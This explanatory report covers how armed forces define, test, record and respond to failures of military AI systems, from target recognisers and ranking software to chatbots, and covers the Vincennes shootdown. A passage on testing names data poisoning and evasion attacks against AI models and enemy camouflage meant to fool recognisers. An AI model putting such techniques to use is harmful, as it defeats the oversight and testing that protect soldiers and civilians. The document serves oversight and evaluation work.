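# Recording and responding to failures of AI systems in military use

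## What counts as a failure of a military AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means software that has learned patterns from large sets of examples. Armed forces use it to find objects in images, rank possible targets, steer drones and missiles, defend ships and bases against air attack, and draft reports. Some of its mistakes kill people, others waste an analyst's time, and many go unnoticed. An armed force can learn from a mistake only if somebody notices it, records it, finds the cause and changes something. Even before that, deciding what counts as a failure is difficult, because a commander, a software supplier and an outside investigator can look at the same event and disagree about whether the AI failed at all.

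### What the systems do, and how they go wrong

Object recognition is the most basic use. A model labels what it finds in drone or satellite pictures, usually with a confidence score. It fails when it labels a bus as a missile launcher or misses a real launcher. Related models for faces and speech fail in different ways, so *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) examines military systems one type at a time. Clearview AI, which matches faces against pictures taken from the internet, has offered its service to Ukraine, where soldiers would probably use it at checkpoints and to identify the dead. An error in that system is a false match. Primer sells software that translates and summarises intercepted speech, and the software's likely error is to flag a harmless local expression as suspect.

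Target ranking software is a type of decision-support system, which ranks, summarises or recommends while a person takes the decision. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli system that outsiders know mainly through journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. It combines phone and messaging records, social media links and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack. The system fails when it gives a civilian a high score. This error is harder to spot than a mislabelled bus because there is no image to check the score against.

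The software in drones and missiles may choose the final target within limits that operators have set, or take over only when jamming cuts the radio link. It can fail by losing its way or locking on to the wrong object. Swarms raise the further question of what a single armed drone does once it loses contact with the rest. Air-defence computers detect and classify incoming objects, and in some modes fire by themselves because a crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile. They fail by shooting at a friendly or civilian aircraft, or by letting a missile through.

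The newest systems are chatbots, which run on large language models, programs that generate text. Suppliers advertise them for briefings and draft reports. A chatbot may invent a source, get a map reference wrong or drop the word "unconfirmed" from a summary, and the faulty text will read as well as a correct one. Wood and colleagues point out that an intelligence tool and a targeting tool can make the same mistake, but the decisions that follow differ in seriousness.

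### Approving, supervising, being able to stop

People keep different amounts of control over these systems. Some systems do nothing until a person approves. Others act on their own while a supervisor watches and can intervene. Being able to stop a system gives less control than supervising it, because a switch may exist when nobody is watching, or when the person watching cannot tell that something has gone wrong. A supervised system carries on if its supervisor is distracted, whereas a weapon that needs approval stays where it is until the approver agrees.

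The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons along similar lines. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An operator may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is not specific enough, so a weapon sent to find one is autonomous. A homing missile that locks on after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be within its seeker's reach when the seeker switches on. The operator can therefore approve a target some time before impact, and the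 scene may change in between.

This vocabulary is not settled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive, so the 2023 definitions may change. Practice may also be changing. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, found that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes a possible future and the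 official was describing the present.

### Failure, incident, near miss

An AI failure is an output or action of an AI system that departs from what it was specified or reasonably expected to do, whether or not harm follows. The definition includes both specifications and reasonable expectations because the two can differ. Suppose a supplier specifies that its recognition software will detect 95 percent of missile launchers and wrongly flag 1 percent of other vehicles. A drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. The software flags about 19 launchers and about 100 harmless vehicles, which meets the specification even though roughly five alerts in six are wrong. An officer who had been told only that the software was "99 percent accurate" could reasonably have expected far fewer false alerts.

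An AI incident is an event in which an AI failure, or reliance on a wrong AI output, causes harm or could have caused it. The definition includes reliance to cover cases like the recogniser, where the software performs as promised and somebody still acts on one of the hundred false alarms. A near miss is an incident that someone or something stopped before harm occurred. A known failure is a failure that at least one tester, user or supplier has noticed, even if nobody recorded it or passed it on. For example, an alarm that a crew has learned to ignore is a known failure, even if the crew has told nobody outside the vehicle.

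Civil definitions differ most over near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the European Union's AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development count only harm that has happened. Civil aviation requires near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). The military reporting scheme proposed in the US House would also cover events in which an AI system "could foreseeably cause" unintended harm, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. One practical reason to count near misses is that they usually leave the crew alive and the equipment intact,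 which makes them easier to investigate than disasters. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open question, for example whether one bad update that sends forty drones off course is one incident or forty.

The Department of Defense defines failure much more broadly. Directive 3000.09 covers any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", with possible causes including human error, faulty human-machine interaction, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. Under this definition, a crew's mistake or a successful enemy trick can count as a failure of the weapon system. The department defines minimising failure as reducing "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level, not to zero, while still carrying out the mission.

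The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition is hard to apply to decision-support software. If a commander orders a strike on a block of flats because software wrongly ranked it as a headquarters, the strike could fairly be called intended, because he meant to hit that building, or unintended, because he did not mean to hit a block of flats. The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so ranking software on a staff officer's computer seems to fall outside it.

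A case from July 2026 is hard to classify without the drone's specification. A Russian drone killed three civilians who were sheltering in southeastern Ukraine. The L.A. Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026) reports that its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Its own software most likely picked the final target, because it carried a powerful computer with pretrained target categories and had no antenna for a human pilot. The parts in the wreck don't show what its makers meant it to attack. If they meant it to attack whatever it found at petrol stations, it worked as designed and they are to blame. If they meant it to find fuel trucks and it flew into a shelter wall, it failed.

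### Where the error comes from, and who gets the blame

Errors enter at four points. The examples are invented.

- The model is wrong. A recogniser that learned from summer photographs labels a snow-covered tractor as an artillery piece. The camera worked and the image is sharp.
- The data fed to the model are wrong. Ranking software puts a warehouse near the top of its list because the target database still records it as an ammunition store. The army moved out a year ago, and a charity now keeps blankets there.
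- The interface misleads. A model rates one vehicle 55 percent likely to be hostile and another 95 percent, and the screen draws the same red box around both.
- The user relies on the system outside its intended use. A staff officer asks a chatbot, which his headquarters bought for summarising documents, for the coordinates of a radar station and copies the answer into a strike plan.

Real failures usually have several causes. Suppose a strike hits the warehouse, and the database entry was out of date. The software had no rule for giving less weight to old entries, the screen did not show the entry's date, and the officer who approved the strike had two minutes and did not ask for a fresh photograph. An investigator can truthfully call this an intelligence failure, an AI failure or an operator error, but each label leads to a different response. If it is an intelligence failure, the office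 that keeps the database must correct the entry and look for others like it. If it is an AI failure, the supplier and the officials who manage the contract must change how the software treats old data. If it is an operator error, the unit retrains or disciplines the officer, but the list and the screen stay the same for the next one.

Each office has some reason to prefer a label that gives the work to another office. But offices can also disagree in good faith. Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people classify the same incident differently, and they see no harm in keeping several classifications side by side, because each is used to answer a different question. However, someone does have to reconcile definitions that carry legal duties. One existing scheme marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". A military log built that way could list all four causes of the warehouse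 strike, so investigators would not have to choose among them in the first week. Any inquiry into a wrong strike has to sort causes like these, including the inquiry that NDTV says the Pentagon announced after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### Two kinds of fidelity

Engineers and testers use "fidelity" for two separate things. System fidelity is how closely a system's behaviour in use matches its specification and test results. Test fidelity is how closely the test conditions resemble those of real use. For example, a recogniser might find 95 of 100 tanks on a desert range in clear weather, but only 60 of 100 on a wooded front in autumn, where crews hide their vehicles under branches and netting. Its behaviour no longer matches its test result, so system fidelity is poor, and the cause is poor test fidelity. If the supplier retrains the model and repeats the test on the same range,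 it will get another good score but learn very little about how the recogniser performs at the front.

Outsiders can seldom judge either kind from published figures. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is a little over nine hours of footage at 24 frames a second, the rate of cinema film, and less than four hours at 60. Their comparison is rough, since well-chosen stills cover far more variety than continuous film, and they acknowledge that the firm probably chose its frames carefully. An outsider would want to know how many of the frames show smoke, snow, decoys or civilian trucks.

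Enemies deliberately make wartime conditions differ from test conditions. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that they can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what a system's sensors pick up. The article also raises a concern about systems that keep learning after delivery. Most military AI is static, so testers can at least measure the system that soldiers will use, but a system that updates itself in the field gradually becomes different from the one they tested.

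### The life of a failure

Dealing with a fault like the screen's identical red boxes takes several steps. Testers may catch it if they watch ordinary soldiers use the screen. Otherwise a crew has to notice it in use. Automatic monitoring helps with some faults, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of commercial AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Someone must then record the fault, along with the software version, the image and what the screen displayed at that moment, or nobody will be able to reconstruct it. An engineer has to trace the wrong decision to the screen rather than to the model behind it. Someone with authority has to restrict the system or order a repair, and check that the repair works. Finally, other units, allies and the supplier's other customers need to hear about the fault. The process can fail at any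 of these steps. If a crew notices the fault but never records it, for example, headquarters will see no sign of it.

Outsiders can follow much less of this in the military than in civil life, partly because of secrecy. Wood and colleagues admit that parts of their survey rest on "educated guesswork", and the revised US targeting doctrine is not publicly available, although it is unclassified; the newest public version dates from 2018. Commercial confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn, and much of what they know about products such as Palantir's targeting truck, Titan, comes from the company's own advertising. Enemy action makes causes harder to identify, because a drone brought down by jamming may leave much the same wreck as one brought down by a software fault, if anyone can reach it. Civil databases of AI incidents also rely heavily on press reports and complaints from the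 people affected, but after a mistaken strike those people may be dead, or on the far side of a front line with no way of knowing that software was involved.

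## How do armed forces test whether an AI system works as specified?

Before an army relies on software that finds tanks in drone video, somebody has to check that it finds them as often as the supplier promised. Several groups do this, from the supplier's engineers to ordinary soldiers, and each should leave a record that the next can use. Outsiders know most about testing in the United States, because the Pentagon publishes many of its test rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how testers should try out AI in realistic conditions, but there is much less public evidence on how closely they follow it.

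### From specification to release

The office that buys the system first writes a specification. For a tank recogniser, it might require the software to detect 90 percent of armoured vehicles in daytime video of temperate countryside and wrongly flag at most 5 percent of other objects. If the specification doesn't cover snow, the supplier can deliver a recogniser that is useless in snow and still fulfil the contract. The test plan then lists the measurements that will show whether the system is good enough. Under the US manual, the plan must also include a model card and a data card. The model card is a short document on what the model can do, where it is weak and how it scored. The data card explains where the data came from and how people labelled them.

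The supplier runs the earliest tests. Its engineers train the model on one set of images, adjust its settings with a validation set, and measure the finished model on a test set. The Department of Defense has suppliers and military testers share that test set so that both evaluate the model in the same way. However, engineers who know the test images can tune the model to them, even unintentionally, so the manual also requires an independent test set that military testers keep from the developers. It must share no images with the other sets and should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. The supplier's own record is mainly a list of scores, which are hard to check without the data and the model, so the manual has testers advise the buying office on getting access to both through the contract.

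A developmental test checks whether a system under development meets its technical specification. The programme manager, the official in charge of the purchase, is responsible for the test. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves the test strategies of certain large programmes, and his developmental testing office wrote the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). For the tank recogniser, testers might run 5,000 labelled clips through the drone's own computer instead of the supplier's much larger one. The choice of computer matters because engineers often compress a model to fit it on small hardware, and compression can change its output. The test report should give the score under each condition and the exact software version.

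An operational test shows whether ordinary military users can do their task with the system in realistic conditions. Each US service has an operational test agency, separate from the office buying the system. A drone crew now operates the recogniser, perhaps at night and with other jobs to do. The Department of Defense requires the agency to measure how often the system performs its task correctly and how often it does something unintended. The agency must also find out whether users can predict what the system will do and notice odd behaviour in time to prevent harm. It writes an evaluation report, and the programme's test team must document any unexpected behaviour. For programmes on a central oversight list, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also reviews the test plans.

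A senior official then uses these reports to decide whether units may have the system. The written decision can set limits, such as daytime use only. Some autonomous weapons also need a separate senior review under Directive 3000.09.

### After release

Most testing of conventional equipment is over once units receive it. An AI model needs checking for longer because both the model and the conditions it operates in keep changing. The Department of Defense requires a monitoring plan, criteria for when to test again, and support for tools that can raise an alert, disengage the system or restore an earlier version. It also wants testers to make it possible to detect data drift, a gradual change in the data that reach the model. A monitoring program can do this without a set of correct answers to compare against. If the share of images on which the recogniser has low confidence rises from 5 to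 20 percent in a month, something has changed, although a person may have to find out whether the cause was the weather, a dirty lens or a change in the enemy's paint. The record at this stage is a log, which somebody has to read for it to be useful.

Every update calls for a regression test, a repeat of earlier tests to check that the change broke nothing. Engineers who alter one line of an ordinary program can often trace which functions depend on it. But retraining a model changes a vast number of internal values together, so an update that improves recognition in snow may worsen it in the desert. Suppose the old recogniser labels 950 of 1,000 stored images correctly and the new one 960. The new version may have got 40 images right that the old one got wrong, and 30 wrong that the old one got right. If most of those 30 show ambulances, the unit is better off with the old version, despite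 its lower score. Testers therefore need to keep the old results and compare the two versions image by image.

Test plans under the manual must state when and how often a model will learn from new data, which tests will follow, and how the programme will track versions. Even training twice on the same data can produce two different models. The independent test set also needs careful handling, because developers learn a little about it each time testers report a score. Under the manual, the set should also grow.

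Buying offices may not find these duties in the documents they work from. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an invented AI programme and an invented conventional one through the planning documents of the Pentagon's standard route for buying software. The core guidance covered modular development and general cybersecurity well, but it covered training data, tracing a model's origins, triggers for retraining, and declining performance poorly or not at all. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps, but programme offices have to find and interpret them on their own. The study examined only documents, so it can't show how many real offices have overlooked something, but the omissions it lists would leave a regression test without a proper baseline.

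### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the recogniser gets through a test without a single failure. How low is its failure rate? If it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p need enough trials that a system with failure rate p would pass them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

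(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality reverses in the second step because ln(1 − p) is negative. The formula gives 299 trials for a failure rate of 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is three divided by the failure rate testers want to rule out. They can rarely afford that many shots with an expensive missile. Thirty shots without a failure only support the claim that it fails less than about 9.5 percent of the time.

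The 299-trial test also often rejects good systems. A recogniser whose true failure rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure, but then they need 473 trials for the same confidence. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 consecutive video frames of one parked tank are much closer to one trial than to 300.

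A crew can't tell from a failure rate per trial how many alerts to believe. When targets are rare, most alerts can be false, as in the earlier example of the missile launchers. Suppose a recogniser has a sensitivity of 90 percent (the share of targets it flags) and a specificity of 95 percent (the share of other objects it correctly ignores). If 20 of 1,000 objects are targets, it flags 18 targets and 49 other objects, so 18 of its 67 alerts, or 27 percent, are right.

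The share of correct alerts changes a great deal if the same recogniser meets a different mix of objects:

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

A supplier that fills half its test set with tanks can therefore truthfully report that 95 percent of alerts were right, but a crew watching a road full of farm traffic will get results close to those in the top row. Plain accuracy is even less informative. With 20 targets among 1,000 objects, the recogniser labels 949 objects correctly, so its accuracy is 94.9 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98 percent. The Department of Defense manual requires two further measures, precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity). But a precision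 figure is of little use to a commander who doesn't know the mix of objects in the test.

### When the front differs from the test range

All these calculations hold only if the system receives the same kinds of case in use as in the test. That condition fails under distribution shift, when the data in use differs from the data that developers and testers used. A recogniser that passed 299 trials in summer may fail on half the tanks in snow, and the 299 results would not show this.

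Testing each combination of conditions separately soon requires too many trials to be practical. Suppose testers care about summer and winter, open and wooded ground, day and night, tanks with and without camouflage, and radio links with and without jamming. That makes 32 combinations, and 299 clean trials for each would come to 9,568. If they instead spread 299 trials over all 32, each combination gets about nine, which even if clean only rule out failure rates above roughly 28 percent. The testers still learn the average failure rate over that mix of conditions, but the average may not apply to a unit that spends the winter in a forest.

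Published accuracy figures for Maven, the Pentagon programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, vary with the conditions. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, reports that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy after a week in early combat trials. In tests whose results became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images came largely from deserts, and its success rate fell in other surroundings.

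The tests behind the 80 and 60 percent figures probably used different objects and images, so the drop doesn't mean that Maven got worse. Neither figure separates missed targets from false alarms, so nobody can work out from them how many alerts were right. Newer accuracy figures do not seem to be public, even though the US military used Maven to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The 2024 figures are a poor guide to the present software, but they do support the point that a single accuracy figure for all terrain would have misled its users.

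Testers usually make up for a shortage of trials with simulation. A simulator can produce thousands of winter forests overnight and lets testers explore failures that would be dangerous in the air. The Department of Defense allows simulation for rare and dangerous conditions if testers validate the simulator, paying particular attention to how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings. They can, for example, fly 50 real missions over snow and then recreate them in the simulator. If the recogniser finds 60 percent of the tanks in the real video and 85 percent in the simulated one, the simulated snow is too easy. Testers cannot make this comparison for conditions where they have no real data, which is where they need simulation most.

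Test fidelity also depends on what is measured. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. For example, after an update a recogniser may draw its boxes more exactly around tanks without helping a crew find tanks any sooner.

Enemy deception is harder to test for than bad weather, because an enemy looks for the cases in which the system fails. A model may confuse a tank with a lorry in only one image in a thousand. But if the enemy discovers that a certain pattern of netting causes the confusion, he can put that netting on every tank, and the failure rate from random trials no longer applies. The manual therefore includes attacks on the AI itself in survivability testing, such as data poisoning (corrupting the data the model learns from) and evasion (altering what its sensors detect). Such tests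 can show whether a known trick works, but they can't give a failure rate for tricks the test team hasn't thought of.

### Why chatbots are harder to test

An image recogniser has a short list of possible outputs, and a person with the original image can usually tell which one was right. A general-purpose language model accepts any question and can answer it in many acceptable ways. Its answer can also change with the wording of the request, or even when the wording stays the same, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. This makes it hard even to write a specification. For example, "summarises reports accurately" doesn't establish whether a summary fails if it omits a minor detail, or only if it omits one that would have changed a decision.

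The US manual contains the Pentagon's most specific rules on independent operational tests of AI, but it does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images and is the kind the Department of Defense is now adopting fastest. The department intends to extend the manual to generative AI once test procedures have matured. Other Pentagon guidance on testing AI gives some direction for chatbots in the meantime. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the department's developmental test office, acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods and tools are still emerging.

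Kane and Chaudhry argue that "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete for these models because they do many tasks and change constantly. They cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. The benchmark dates from 2025 and the models have changed a lot since, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to today's systems. The wide range is still a good reason not to judge a chatbot by one overall score.

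A buying office can reduce the amount of testing needed by approving a chatbot only for particular tasks. If the task is summarizing intelligence reports, the office could require that every map reference match the original, that the summary add no new facts, and that it keep every "unconfirmed" label. Analysts could then check 299 summaries against those rules. These checks would not show how well the same chatbot suggests targets, though nothing in the chatbot itself stops a staff officer from asking it to.

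### Fewer overseers in Washington

While AI has made testing harder, the United States has cut the office that oversees operational tests. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had reached troops with serious faults. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, and to end its contractor support within days. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and promised to save more than $300 million a year.

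Sources disagree about the size of the office before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 20 of them vacant. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a breakdown by department that adds up to 89. Both give 30 posts after the cut, and GAO's breakdown shows a rise to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, though Breaking Defense notes that some left because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them.

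The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare among the fields where expertise ran short, which matters for AI because jamming and deception are among the hardest conditions to test. The end of a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

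Staff also worry that the armed services could avoid some operational tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route for buying weapons. Only 15 of roughly 110 such projects were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The lawmakers also complained that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the testing office had missed the deadline for sending Congress a report on the effects of the cuts, and still had not sent it by May 2026.

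The lawmakers are open critics of Hegseth, and much of GAO's evidence comes from staff who had lost colleagues to the cuts, so both may be biased. The cuts affected all kinds of weapons and reduced the staff who oversee testing, while the services' own test agencies still run the trials. Nobody has publicly identified an AI system that reached troops with a fault that the larger office would have caught. This is only weak reassurance, because auditors are unlikely to find a fault that no tester documented.

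### Fielding as a way of testing

The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, went further in its January 2026 AI strategy, which lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" it wants to eliminate wherever they slow experiments and fielding. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The withheld test set and much else in the 2024 manual look like departmental policy, not law, so the board could presumably waive them. The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release, and states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech the same month, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treated barriers in testing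 as "operational risks".

There are strong arguments for fielding an AI system quickly. A test range can't reproduce a determined enemy, and an enemy can change his camouflage while a target-recognition system spends two years in testing. Soldiers also find faults that testers never imagined. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the 18th Airborne Corps worked with frontline users and technology companies to develop the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

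The older test system also had faults. An earlier GAO audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), compared Pentagon policy with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The department accepted most of the audit's 13 recommendations at least in part, but the Navy rejected one on building continuing user feedback into its test plans.

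Operational use can also provide the large number of trials that formal tests lack. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which may take years on a test range but only a few days for a system that a whole army uses. Former senior defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* said that the 2025 cuts to US military testing could speed up fielding but risked removing independent oversight.

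Critics doubt that the department can check commercial models at this pace. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take far longer than the Pentagon took with its contracts for four commercial models. Kane and Chaudhry think removing old barriers is necessary but not enough. They write that the department has gone from one to eight suppliers of advanced models on its most secret networks without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. They add that the department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

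Useful testing may be possible within thirty days. Checking 299 answers on each of four tasks, at ten minutes an answer, would take about 200 hours, or a week for five analysts. But the analysts would need the questions and marking rules before the model came out, and a month leaves little time to observe how units work with the model.

The stronger objection to learning from use is that it only works if people record the faults. A use counts as a trial only if someone checks the output and logs the result, including the successes. Nobody can work out the failure rate from a thousand unchecked outputs. Some faults are much easier to see than others. In the example with 20 targets, the crew can look at the 49 false alerts and find a tractor or a shed. The two tanks that the recogniser missed produce no alert, so the crew may never know about them unless somebody reviews the video later. If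 the supplier retrains the model on the crew's complaints alone, it will raise fewer false alarms but may well miss more tanks. The January strategy calls for feedback "within days not years" and for measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not for a count of errors.

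## Why do operators miss or accept a machine's errors?

Feedback from troops can improve a system only if the troops notice its errors. When a drone crew accepts a wrong label, the log shows an ordinary confirmed target, so nobody has a reason to review it. Crews also reject correct outputs.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by confirming a bus as a missile launcher because the software drew a box around it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and so might never look at the corner of the picture where the real launcher stood. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's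 advice in favour of their own judgement, even with evidence that the machine is more reliable.

How much trust is right depends on who is more accurate. Suppose a crew member and a computer each judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. The crew member is right with probability h, the computer with probability m, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the computer is

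m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

If the operator is right 77 percent of the time and the computer 95 percent, the computer is right in 85 percent of their disagreements. If snow or decoys cut the computer's accuracy to 50 percent, it is right in only 23 percent of them. This calculation assumes that friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common, and that mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one is as serious as the reverse, which is far from true when the mistake is shooting down an airliner. It still shows that deferring to the computer can be sensible in some conditions and dangerous in others. To decide when to defer, the crew would need to know the computer's accuracy in the current conditions, which testers seldom know.

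Checking also takes time. If a recogniser raises 200 alerts in a shift and 99 percent are right, a crew that spends a minute on each alert works for more than three hours to find two errors. After a few weeks, most people would check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

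Time pressure and workload make a machine's errors harder to catch, because a crew with a minute to decide, or with three other jobs, may be unable to check its answer. People then fall back on what they already believed, which may be the computer's answer or their own first guess, so haste can lead them to accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Training affects how well a crew knows the system's weaknesses and whether its members can do the task without the machine.

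The display also affects whether operators catch errors. They are more likely to trust a weak guess if the screen draws the same box around it as around a near certainty, and to ignore true alarms if they see many false ones. In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It stopped so often with obscure error messages that hospital staff got used to pressing "P" to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine malfunctioned, they pressed "P" again. Six patients received overdoses, and three died. Dickerson concludes that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is not a safeguard, because nobody can concentrate for long on a job that mostly involves doing nothing.

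### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US warship Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships, when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, helps classify them and matches weapons to targets. Its data showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

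The crew's version of events reached the top of the chain of command. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the first public statement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation. Crowe had said the plane was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, at no more than 475 miles an hour, inside the corridor.

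The crew had about four minutes between the plane's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Official accounts blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to it. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), the fullest later analysis, puts more weight on the display. Aegis showed the plane's altitude but not whether the plane was climbing or descending. To find out, operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on a scratch pad during a battle. They may have misread the shrinking distance to the plane as a shrinking altitude.

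Another explanation is confusion over the airliner's track number, the label a crew uses for an aircraft. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new number, while its old one went to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about an aircraft that really was descending. Ding presents both explanations without choosing between them.

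Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Ding's account supports a weaker claim, that the system supplied accurate data and the crew reported something else. If the operators misread the altitude or asked about the wrong track, they thought they were passing on the computer's information and did not distrust it.

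An engineer and government auditors had already warned about Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with similar systems. In the mid-1970s he argued for an indicator showing how fast altitude was changing, and by his own account ended up screaming at his boss about it. Auditors at the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) interviewed officials between September 1987 and March 1988 and listed many limits in the testing of Aegis. In sea trials, for example, crews could often guess when a test attack would come and from which direction.

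The response focused on people. *Time* summed up the leaked findings in the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*, and Ding counts more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the investigation report and none to RCA. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a memorandum to the head of US Central Command that approves the recommendations as amended and calls for an administrative censure to be withdrawn. The only change to the software process that Ding mentions came much later. The US military is now moving Aegis to continuous development, with smaller and more frequent updates.

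### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

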